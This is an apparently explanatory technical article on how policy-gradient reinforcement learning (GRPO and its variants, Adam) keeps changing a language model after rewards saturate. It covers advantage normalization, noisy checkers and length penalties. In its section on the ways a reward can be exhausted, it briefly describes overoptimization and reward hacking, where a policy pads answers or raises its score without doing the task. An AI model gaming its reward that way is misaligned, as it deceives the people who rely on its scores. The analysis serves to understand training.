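# What happens to a policy when reinforcement learning continues after the reward signal is exhausted

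## How rewards change a model, and how the signal runs out

Reinforcement learning is one of the later stages of training a modern language model, after pretraining has produced a model that predicts text. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make the high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers call the model trained this way the policy, because training changes its probability distribution over the possible answers to each prompt.

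The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true quality of an answer, which is usually impractical to measure thousands of times an hour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests, and the score is often just 1 or 0. RLHF can score qualities that no program could check, such as tone and helpfulness, but its scores reflect the reward model's mistakes.

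Late in a run, either kind of score may stop indicating which answers are better. Even then, the training loop keeps updating the model until somebody ends the run.

### One training step

For example, a prompt might ask "What is 17 × 24?", whose answer is 408. The policy writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It draws each token at random from the probabilities it predicts, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Each sampled answer is a rollout, and a group is a set of rollouts that training compares with each other. In a group of eight, six rollouts might end in 408 and two in 398. The checker would then give a reward of 1 to each of the six correct rollouts and 0 to the other two.

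These raw rewards are a poor guide to how hard to push. A correct answer deserves little extra weight if the policy nearly always gets the sum right. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, and the result is the rollout's advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a separate network to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, does without that network. It uses the group's own mean reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

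Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward of rollout i. In the example the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The rarer outcome always gets the larger number. With seven correct and one wrong, as a table in *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) has it, the values are +0.38 and −2.65.

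The advantages then weight the policy gradient. Leaving aside how implementations average over tokens, it is

gradient = (1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here G is the number of rollouts, x is the prompt, and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the policy assigns to answer yᵢ. The gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of that answer fastest. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative advantage moves them in the opposite direction.

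The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether or not the step it belongs to is correct. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to 500 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and had another language model grade each reasoning step. In the wrongly answered problems, 51.5% of the steps were correct, and GRPO gives all of them a negative advantage along with the mistakes.

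Finally, the optimizer, usually Adam or a variant, updates the parameters using the gradient and a running average of earlier gradients. The loop then repeats with new prompts and rollouts. Because all prompts share the same parameters, an update from 17 × 24 also shifts the probabilities of answers to prompts outside the batch. This allows training to generalize, but it can also change behavior that nobody scored.

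Most recipes add one or more restraints. One of these, clipping, deals with stale data. Trainers often take several optimizer steps on one batch of rollouts, so by the later steps the policy has changed from the one that generated them. For each token, clipping divides the current probability by the probability under the policy that generated the data. Once this ratio passes a set limit, the token no longer contributes to the update. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets the upper limit at 1.28.

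KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The KL penalty is β times the divergence between the policy and a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before reinforcement learning. It applies throughout the run, so each update includes some pull back towards the reference model. The weight β varies a good deal between papers. Yu and colleagues set it to 0.001 in their main experiments, and Zhu and colleagues leave the penalty out.

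Policy entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. For the next token, it is −Σ π(v) log π(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It is high when several tokens are plausible and zero when one token has all the probability. Some training recipes add a bonus for entropy to keep the policy from settling too early on one way of answering.

### Four meanings of "exhausted"

Researchers call a reward signal exhausted or saturated in at least four situations, but the reward's gradient falls to zero in only one of them.

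When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is 0. If all eight rollouts reach 408, for example, every reward is 1 and so is the mean. Eight failures also give advantages of 0. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun et al., 2026) shows that the sum for such a zero-variance group is exactly zero. (Strictly, the GRPO formula gives 0/0 here, but implementations add a small constant to the denominator or, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) does, set the advantage to 0.) The rollouts themselves can still differ. *TRCA* (2026) notes that when agents act over many steps, two failed attempts can differ in everything except the outcome.

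Rewards within a group can also differ only slightly, or for reasons that have little to do with quality. This is especially likely in RLHF, because a reward model outputs a continuous score and seldom gives two answers the same score. Two equally good explanations of 17 × 24 might score 0.71 and 0.70. The advantages are then nonzero, so the optimizer still updates the policy, even though the 0.01 difference may be only error in the reward model.

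A non-zero advantage that carries no information can still raise or lower a model's scores by a few points. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this almost directly in *Save Your Saturated Data*. They trained on easy problems and added fictitious zero rewards to each group of correct answers before computing the advantages, so every correct rollout received the same positive advantage, whether the solution was good or clumsy. For Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter open model, the average over eight benchmarks was 38.7 with plain GRPO and between 32.4 and 36.6 with the added zeros, depending on how many there were. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B improved from 28.9 to 30.7 with three zeros. In a similar experiment, He and colleagues used invented rewards between 0 and 1. When they applied these only to all-correct groups, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.8%, with a spread of about 1.5 points between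 repeated runs.

Exhaustion can also mean that the policy keeps improving on its training problems while held-out scores stay flat. *Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a run close to this pattern. Training Qwen3-4B on MATH with plain GRPO raised its MATH accuracy from 82.5% to 86.4%. During training, its score on AIME 2025, a much harder competition, hovered around 25%, and entropy was also flat. The model could still improve, because the same model and data gave about 40% on AIME 2025 when half the rollouts were sampled in a more exploratory way. This change in sampling does not always help. When Yang and colleagues tried it on a stricter selection of easy problems, Qwen3-4B scored 10.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 27.4% with plain GRPO.

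Finally, the proxy reward can keep rising while true quality falls. For example, if a reward model scores longer answers slightly higher, a policy may answer 408 and then add three paragraphs of reassurance. The gradient is strong and consistent, but it moves the policy toward worse answers. This is usually called overoptimization. Reward hacking is the narrower case in which the policy raises its score without doing the intended task.

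### The arithmetic of equal rewards

If rewards are 0 or 1 and the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability p, the variance of a single reward is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. A group of eight independent rollouts has zero reward variance when all are correct, with probability p⁸, or all are wrong, with probability (1 − p)⁸. The chance of a zero-variance group is therefore p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

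| Success rate p | Reward variance p(1 − p) | Chance that all 8 rewards are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 92% |

The table is symmetric, so a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time gives an all-equal group just as often as one it solves 99% of the time. Larger groups are all-equal less often. At p = 0.99, using 64 rollouts instead of eight reduces the share of all-equal groups from 92% to 53%, but requires eight times the sampling.

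Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) prove in *ThinkPrior* that under GRPO's normalization every mixed group has the same sum of squared advantages, whether it splits four to four or seven to one. As the policy improves on a prompt, mixed groups therefore become less frequent, but the sum for each one does not shrink.

Groups whose rewards are all equal make up a large part of ordinary training. Yu and colleagues examined the logs of a standard GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight. They found that 9,922 of the 16,882 training steps (58.8%) produced such groups, which took up more than 46 million generated tokens. The share of such steps was 53.6% early in the run, 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late.

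This is one run, and the count combines all-correct and all-wrong groups, so it does not show that the policy had mastered its problems. A success rate of 92.5% on every prompt would produce the early figure, but so would a rate of 7.5%. He and colleagues separated the two kinds of group in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% all correct. Across their models, the combined share ranged from 28% in the largest to 45% in the smallest, on problems they had picked for intermediate difficulty. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) gives the upward trend some support outside mathematics, reporting that the share of all-equal groups also tended to increase while agents were trained to operate phone apps.

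### What is left when the reward term is zero

In a step made up entirely of zero-variance groups, the reward contributes nothing, and Yu and colleagues conclude that only the KL term guides the policy. That is right for the loss function, but the parameters can also change for other reasons. Adam's running average still contains gradients from earlier steps. Many setups also use weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step; Yu and colleagues used a small amount in their main experiments. An entropy bonus, if used, also continues to affect the parameters. If the batch contains even one mixed group, its gradient changes the parameters that all the other prompts depend on.

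Some recipes omit some of these forces. He and colleagues trained with β set to 0. Zhu and colleagues use neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus, and before the update they discard groups whose rewards are all equal.

None of the remaining influences on the policy seems to produce new behaviour. The KL penalty alone would pull the policy back to its reference model, and the optimizer's running average fades within a limited number of steps unless something renews it. A policy that has solved all its training problems should therefore stay the same or return slowly to its starting point.

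An experiment by Yang and colleagues is hard to reconcile with that. They trained their plain GRPO baseline for two epochs only on MATH problems that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts. They describe the advantages on such data as almost always close to zero. Yet Qwen3-4B's score rose from 13.1% to 27.4% on AIME 2025 and from 19.6% to 32.0% on AIME 2024. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 38.9% to 31.3%. The smaller model's average rose only slightly, from 28.2 to 28.9.

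A signal of exactly zero should stop learning, yet policies keep changing. The table above partly explains why. Eight successes out of eight do not establish that a problem's true success rate, p, is 1. A problem with a true success rate of 95% passes that filter about two times in three, and about a third of its later groups of eight will contain a failure, usually a single rollout with an advantage of −2.65. A "saturated" training set can therefore still produce rare but full-sized updates. It is unclear from this arithmetic whether those updates account for the doubled AIME score, or why they would also have lowered the model's science score.

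## How reward normalization magnifies small differences

GRPO normalizes advantages by dividing them by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a lone failure among eight rollouts receives an advantage of −2.65. This keeps advantages at a steady size whatever the scale of the rewards, but it also makes a tiny gap in reward count as much as a large one.

### What the division does

Suppose a reward model gives four explanations of 17 × 24 a reward of 0.901 and four others 0.900. The mean is 0.9005 and the standard deviation is 0.0005, so subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. If the rewards were 1 and 0 instead, the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5, and the advantages would be the same. Adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes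 the advantages.

Seven rewards of 1 and one of 0 have a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of √7/8, about 0.331. The failure gets (0 − 0.875)/0.331 = −2.65, and each success gets 0.125/0.331 = +0.38. Seven scores of 0.901 and one of 0.900 would produce exactly the same numbers. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which averages over G − 1 instead of G, and get −2.47 and +0.35.)

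*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no normalized advantage in a group of G rollouts can exceed √(G − 1) in size, which is 2.65 for eight rollouts and 3.87 for sixteen. With only two rollouts, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, normalization preserves only the sign of the difference between their rewards. So as rewards converge, the advantages stay the same size even though the differences behind them shrink.

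The small constant that implementations add to the denominator weakens this effect when rewards are extremely close. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that recommend films, books and music, adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation. Other formulas add the constant to the variance before taking the square root. The same constant then weakens the effect far more, because the square root of 0.0001 is 0.01. The table gives the advantage of a rollout whose reward is one standard deviation above the mean. Without the constant, this advantage would be exactly 1.

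| Standard deviation of the rewards | 0.0001 added to the standard deviation | 0.0001 added to the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 0.0005 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| 0.00001 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

With eight rollouts and rewards of 0 or 1, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33, so the small constant added to the standard deviation before dividing makes no difference. It matters only when rewards are continuous and their spread is close to the size of the constant.

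### Low reward variance without the division

If GRPO only subtracted the mean, rewards of 0.901 and 0.900 would give advantages of ±0.0005, a thousandth of what rewards of 1 and 0 would give. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound scales as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes it ten times longer. The gradient shrinks along with the variance, and so do the higher derivatives, which keeps the gradient from growing back quickly. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but it holds however accurately the reward model ranks answers.

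Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with RLOO, an algorithm that subtracts a baseline from rewards but doesn't divide by their standard deviation. A strong reward model stood in for true quality. They squeezed its scores together while preserving their order to make a proxy with perfect accuracy and a reward variance of only 0.11. Another proxy ranked just 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.63. The perfect proxy raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones. Across all the reward functions, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the first epoch's gain in proxy reward and 0.83 with the gain in true quality. In longer runs, the advantage of the less accurate proxies shrank because true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

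As the scores converge, the reward's gradient fades and learning slows. This is a nuisance early in a run, but late in a run it usefully limits further changes to the policy. GRPO removes that limit by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. The division may not restore all the lost speed, however, because Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold under GRPO.

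### Why right-or-wrong rewards are mostly safe

When rewards are 0 or 1, the division does surprisingly little. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that a mixed group's whole contribution to the gradient is

σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, s̄₊ is the average of ∇ log π over the correct rollouts, and s̄₋ is the same average over the wrong ones. Without the division by σ, the multiplier is σ² instead of σ. When four of eight rollouts are correct, the multiplier is 0.5 with the division and 0.25 without it. When seven are correct, the values are 0.33 and 0.11.

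The division therefore enlarges the update by a factor of 2 for an even split and about 3 for a lone failure. Li, Jiang and colleagues prove that for groups of eight, these factors differ from one another by at most 1.51 times. Multiplying every update by nearly the same number is much like choosing a higher learning rate. The bound is looser for larger groups. With 64 rollouts, the factor for a lone failure is about four times that for an even split.

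Li, Jiang and colleagues trained recommenders on 0/1 rewards in ten combinations of model and dataset, and compared normalizing by the group's standard deviation with normalizing by the whole batch's. Group normalization did better in six combinations and worse in four, with differences in recall ranging from −0.35 to +1.21 percentage points.

Still, a group with one failure gives a noisier update than an evenly split group. The sum of squared advantages is the same in every mixed group, so the random part of the update is also the same size, provided each rollout's gradient has an independent random part of similar size. The informative part shrinks with σ, so a group with seven successes and one failure has about two thirds of the signal-to-noise ratio of an even one. Without dividing by σ, both parts would shrink by the same factor, which would leave the ratio unchanged but give that group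 less weight in the batch.

### Continuous rewards and amplified noise

Learned rewards have no such minimum spread. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write each reward as r = f + ε, where f is the answer's real quality and ε is the reward model's error. The group's variance is then roughly Var(f) + τ², where τ² is the variance of the error, and the division rescales this total to 1 however much of it is error. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for the error and 0.3 for real quality, error makes up 10% of the variance. If training has made the answers so alike that the standard deviation of quality is only 0.03, error makes up 92%, and the advantages are as large as before.

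Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the division by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without it on 10,000 user prompts, using a learned reward model and eight rollouts per prompt. Removing it raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another language model compares answers, from 48.7% to 52.6%. The win rate on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, with error margins of about three or four points on each figure. The answers also became slightly more varied. They report that the division had little effect on mathematics with 0/1 rewards. This contrast supports their explanation, but the comparison covers whole runs and does not isolate the late stage, when quality differences have nearly disappeared.

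Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to add useful words to search queries and documents, and rewarded it for the quality of the resulting search ranking. A query's ranking depends on which version of each document it is compared with. There were too many combinations to try, so they averaged the reward over a random sample, which left a sampling variance of about 0.00001. Even when all the rollouts in a group were equally good, GRPO scaled that variance up to 1 and assigned large advantages at random.

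On a medical collection, training achieved almost nothing when rewards were divided by their standard deviation. With a standard keyword search, the untrained model had a ranking score of 0.363, and the best recipe, which subtracted the group mean without dividing, reached 0.403. Three other recipes scored between 0.364 and 0.376. Two of them divided by the standard deviation, one using the group's and the other the batch's. The third differed from the best recipe only in lacking an adjustment that stops irrelevant documents, which outnumber everything else in a batch, from dominating the update. Removing the division was therefore necessary in this setting but not sufficient.

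Fractional rewards can cause similar trouble without any error. Li, Jiang and colleagues tried rewarding a recommended title by the share of people on a Reddit thread who had named it. If one list in a group includes a film that one person in 40 suggested, and every other list scores zero, that list's reward of 0.025 becomes an advantage of +2.65. The advantage would be the same if all 40 people had suggested the film. One such run, with Llama-3.2-3B, diverged, and its KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Qwen3.5-2B trained normally with the same reward and division plus extra controls on list length, and the division even helped. The researchers therefore treat the 40-fold magnification as a worst case.

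### A length penalty that takes over

Many developers subtract a small penalty from the reward for long answers to make reasoning models cheaper to run. When a group has both right and wrong answers, correctness affects the rewards much more than the penalty does, but if the answers are all right or all wrong, the rewards differ only because of the answers' lengths.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with groups of sixteen answers. One of their rewards gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, then subtracted 0.3 × length in tokens/8,192. If every answer in a group is correct, and half are 2,000 tokens long and half 2,100, their rewards differ by less than 0.004. After normalization, however, the shorter answers get an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1. In a group where half the answers are correct, the same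 100 tokens would change an answer's advantage by only about 0.007.

By step 400 of the run, the average answer had shrunk from 5,553 tokens to 3,279, while accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark had fallen only from 88.8% to 86.8%. By step 1,200, answers averaged 561 tokens and accuracy was 68.0%. A run rewarded only for correctness still scored 88.8% at step 1,000.

A length penalty would have this effect if it determined the advantages in groups whose answers were equally correct, but the rest of the study is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues also gave short correct answers a bonus and applied a separate length term, with weight β, to wrong answers. With β at 0.01, accuracy fell to 65.4% by step 800, and they conclude that even a minute penalty on wrong answers causes collapse. But one of their two runs with β = 0 also collapsed, ending at 59.6%, while the other ended at 84.4%. Their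 printed formula penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, whereas their explanation assumes the reverse. They describe advantages that diverge to infinity as lengths converge, but with sixteen rollouts an advantage cannot exceed 3.87.

A simpler explanation for the results at both β = 0.01 and β = 0 is that normalization magnifies the brevity bonus, which is the only difference in reward between rollouts when the whole group is correct. Testing this would require a run with the same rewards but without the division step in normalization, which the study does not include.

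### When the checker makes mistakes

The safety of 0/1 rewards depends on the checker being right. Suppose it wrongly fails 2% of correct answers, perhaps because it does not recognize "four hundred and eight" as 408, and never passes a wrong answer. When half of the policy's answers are correct, 50% of all answers are real failures and 1% are false ones, so about 2% of the failures are errors. At 99% accuracy, 1% are real failures and 1.98% are false ones, so about two thirds of the answers that training pushes down are correct.

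| True accuracy | Answers the checker fails | Share of those that are correct | Expected GRPO gradient, relative to a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 2% | 0.98 |
| 90% | 11.8% | 15% | 0.91 |
| 99% | 3.0% | 66% | 0.57 |
| 99.9% | 2.1% | 95% | 0.22 |

The checker's errors also create mixed groups. When the policy is 99% accurate, a perfect checker would mark at least one failure in 7.7% of groups of eight, while this one does so in 21.5%. These groups usually have only one marked failure, which receives an advantage of −2.65.

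The last column uses a formula for random checker errors, proved by El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. The expected gradient keeps its direction but shrinks by the factor (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) σ/σ̃, where ρ⁺ is the rate of false passes, ρ⁻ is the rate of false failures, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and observed rewards. If rewards are not divided by their standard deviation, the factor is 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, or 0.98 at every level of accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues also prove that with a fixed KL penalty, training on noisy rewards settles at a lower accuracy than training on clean ones, but above the reference model.

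On average, updates keep the same direction even when most failures are correct answers marked wrong, because random errors affect all kinds of correct answer equally and their effects cancel out over many groups. They do not cancel within a single update, and the noise grows relative to the signal as accuracy rises. Real checkers can also make systematic errors. If a checker always rejects ½ when the stored answer is 0.5, these errors all push the policy in the same direction, and it learns to avoid writing fractions. The theorem does not cover that case, because it assumes that errors depend only on the prompt and on whether the answer is correct.

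El Mansouri and colleagues trained without the division and deliberately flipped some rewards, with 10% false passes and 20% false failures. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH fell from 52.2% with clean rewards to 39.5%. Correcting the rewards with the known error rates raised it to 45.2%.

Under GRPO, this correction has no effect by itself, because it only shifts and rescales the rewards and normalization undoes both. The full method therefore also replaces the denominator with an estimate of the clean standard deviation. In one test, with a reward model as the checker, the full method scored 79.1% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 76.5% for plain GRPO. A version that corrected the rewards but kept the usual denominator scored 72.8%. By the paper's own algebra, that version computes the same advantages as plain GRPO, so the 3.7-point gap between them is probably chance. That gap is larger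 than the full method's 2.6-point gain over plain GRPO.

### Alternatives to the group's standard deviation

DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, still divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, but it discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples new ones until the batch is full. Bay and Yearick estimate how common such groups are, using 215,608 mathematics problems with 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no reward gradient, and with groups of 64, 17% still would give none.

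This filter saves optimizer steps but requires more sampling, and it does not remove groups whose scores differ only slightly. A group with scores of 0.900 and 0.901 still passes. Groups that are mixed only because of a checker error also pass. In the example with 99% accuracy, about 64% of the groups that DAPO keeps would contain no wrong answer.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, filter more strictly. They rank prompts by reward variance and keep only the top ones, up to a chosen share of the batch's total variance. They report better performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. The filter removes groups with nearly equal rewards as long as other prompts in the batch still have a wide spread. If the whole batch is saturated, it still keeps the groups with the most variance, however small, whether that variance comes from quality or from error.

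Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch has a similar weakness. A prompt with scores of 0.900 and 0.901 gets almost no weight if rewards elsewhere in the batch vary widely. But if the policy solves every prompt 99% of the time, the batch's standard deviation is about 0.1. A lone failure in a group of eight then gets an advantage of −0.875/0.1, or roughly −8.8, which is more than three times its advantage under GRPO.

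Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, saw instability of this kind. They trained Qwen3 models on 5,000 easy problems and on 5,000 harder ones, with and without dividing by the batch's standard deviation. On the easy problems, the standard deviation soon dropped, and without the division training was more stable and the models were more accurate. On the harder ones, it stayed high, and the division made little difference. They present these results as curves, without final scores. In another comparison, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation did better than dividing by the group's. Batch-wide scaling may therefore improve on GRPO but still be worse than no division once the problems become easy.

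Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") drops the division. (It also changes how the loss averages over tokens, which affects answer length.) This is the most direct remedy for noisy continuous rewards, and the experiments on learned rewards and search favour it. Its drawback is that hard prompts get less relative weight than under GRPO. Bay and Yearick explain that, in the limit of large groups, Dr. GRPO maximizes the average success rate p, while GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so under GRPO an extra percentage point of success counts more than twice as much on a prompt with a 5% or 95% success rate as on one at 50%, and five times as much at 1% or 99%.

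The extra weight helps little on prompts the policy has nearly solved, but it can substantially raise the success rate on those it almost always fails. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter in place of a language model. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter had an average success rate of 99% under GRPO and 88% under Dr. GRPO.

Without the division, the size of the gradient also depends on the scale of the rewards, which changes how strongly a given KL penalty constrains the policy. A smaller gradient also doesn't necessarily change the model less, because Adam rescales the gradient before updating the parameters.

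## How the optimizer keeps taking full-sized steps

The optimizer determines how far a gradient of a given size moves the policy. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a fixed learning rate, so gradients 100 times smaller move the weights 100 times less. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, which offsets much of this reduction. A policy trained with Adam can therefore keep changing at close to its old pace even when the reward supplies little information.

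### Adam's update

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient g, called the momentum, and a running average of its square:

m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g

v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²

It then changes the weight by

η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

where η is the learning rate and the hats mark a correction for both averages having started at zero. Common settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, a small constant that prevents division by zero. (β₁ and β₂ are unrelated to the KL weight β.)

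If a weight's gradient is steady, m̂ and √v̂ both equal its size. They cancel, and the weight moves one learning rate per step.

| Steady gradient | Adam's step, in learning rates | Step of plain gradient descent, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 | 1/100 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.50 | 1/10,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01 | 1/1,000,000 |

The first hundredfold drop in the gradient reduces Adam's step by 1%. The second halves the step, because √v̂ has fallen to the size of ε. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) derives the same halfway point for DPO, a method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (Nishimori and Parmas, 2026) studies a training objective whose gradient shrinks near the best action. Adam offset the shrinkage there too, to a degree that depended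 on ε.

Gradients in RLVR are small enough for ε to affect Adam's step size. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured η/(√v̂ + ε) for each weight at step 50 of a GRPO run on coding problems. With η at 10⁻⁶, most values lay between 1 and 10, so the denominators were 10 to 100 times ε. If every gradient in that run shrank a hundredfold and stayed that small, Adam's steps would eventually shrink by 50% to 90%, compared with 99% for plain gradient descent.

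The adjustment is also slow. Right after gradients drop a hundredfold, the denominator still reflects the old ones, so Adam's steps shrink a hundredfold too. The old gradients dominate v for about 9,200 steps at β₂ = 0.999 and about 180 at β₂ = 0.95. The runs in *Do We Need Adam?* lasted 270 to 500 steps. Adam therefore compensates well for gradients that are small throughout training but, with the usual β₂ of 0.999, poorly for a signal that vanishes near the end of a short run.

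*The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that step sizes persist in practice. When the two decay rates are equal, Adam's step is the sign of the momentum times 1/√(1 + r), where r is the variance of recent gradients divided by their squared mean. During RLHF of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with decay rates between 0.90 and 0.95, the distribution of a rescaled r barely changed from early to late training and stayed close to what gradients with no consistent direction would produce. The same was true in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), so noisy steps also occur outside reinforcement learning.

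### Steady pushes and accumulated noise

The length of each step is a poor guide to where a weight ends up. If the gradient has the same sign and size for 1,000 steps, the weight moves 1,000 learning rates, which is 0.001 at η = 10⁻⁶. If the gradient is pure noise, momentum averages much of it away, and a typical step is only about 0.23 learning rates. Each gradient still contributes about one learning rate in total, spread over the steps that follow. Because these contributions have random signs, 1,000 of them typically move the weight about √1,000, or 32, learning rates.

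Most gradients contain both a steady part and noise. If the steady part is 1% as large as the noise, it moves the weight by 10 times the learning rate in 1,000 steps, while the noise moves it by 32 times the learning rate. The two movements are equal after 10,000 steps. In general, if the steady part is s times as large as the noise, they are equal after 1/s² steps.

As the reward signal runs out, noise makes up more of each update. Suppose the share of mixed groups in each batch falls tenfold, while each remaining mixed group is as informative as before. The steady part of the batch gradient falls tenfold, but the noise falls only by a factor of √10, about 3.2, because independent errors partly cancel and their sum scales with the square root of the number of groups. Once v̂ has adjusted, and provided ε is still negligible, Adam scales the total back up. Noise then moves the weights as fast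 as before, while the steady part moves them about a third as fast.

### When the gradient is exactly zero

Momentum keeps moving the weights after the gradient disappears. At β₁ = 0.9, it shrinks by a tenth per step, so a weight that had been moving one learning rate per step travels about 9 more learning rates (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + ...). At β₁ = 0.99, the total would be closer to 100.

*ANCORA* (2026), a study of self-play training, includes this effect in its analysis. In its example, the policy succeeds once in 256 attempts, so 97% of groups of eight contain no success and supply no gradient, and momentum continues for about ten steps. But the optimizer updates on whole batches. If a batch held 64 groups of eight, its gradient would be zero only about one time in seven, so momentum would seldom continue for long without a new gradient.

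Momentum can keep driving updates on a batch after clipping has suppressed the current gradient, according to an analysis by Fontana and colleagues cited in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026).

While the gradient is zero, v decays too, by 0.1% per step, so Adam divides the next nonzero gradient by a smaller number. After 1,000 steps with zero gradient, a new gradient of the old size moves the weight about 1.7 learning rates in total, instead of the usual one. After many thousands of such steps, the first step from a new gradient approaches 3.2 learning rates, and the total movement approaches 32.

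Occasional nonzero gradients are more realistic than thousands of zeros in a row. Suppose one step in 100 has a nonzero gradient, always of the same size. The running average of squared gradients, v, settles near a hundredth of that gradient's square, so each nonzero gradient moves the weight by about 10 times the learning rate. Over 1,000 steps, ten such gradients with random signs typically produce a net movement of about 10 × √10, or 32, times the learning rate, which is about as much as noise at every step would cause.

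Adam could have enlarged the few gradients from rare failures, which may help explain why the policy in Yang and colleagues' experiment changed so much on problems it had already solved. This does not explain why the AIME score rose.

### Weight decay and rounding

AdamW, a common variant of Adam, adds weight decay by multiplying every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. With a learning rate η of 10⁻⁶ and a decay coefficient λ of 0.1, a weight of 0.02 shrinks by 0.000002 over 1,000 steps, which is twice the learning rate. With λ = 0.01, as in the run that Mukherjee and colleagues measured, each step would remove a hundred-millionth of the weight, a change so small that it is lost to rounding even in 32-bit precision. Weight decay at these settings is too weak to explain noticeable changes in a policy.

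Unlike this decay, the KL penalty's gradient enters m and v along with the reward's, so Adam rescales it. If the KL penalty supplies the only gradient for long enough, v̂ adjusts to its scale. Even a penalty with a very small weight can then pull the policy back toward the reference model in nearly full-sized steps.

Rounding can also erase ordinary updates. For a weight near 0.02, the 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only values about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.000001 changes nothing. Trainers usually avoid this by applying updates to a 32-bit master copy and rounding it to 16 bits to generate answers. The 16-bit weight changes once the master copy has moved about 0.00006, or 61 times the learning rate of 0.000001. That takes 61 steps if the updates push steadily in one direction, but typically about 3,700 if they are pure noise.

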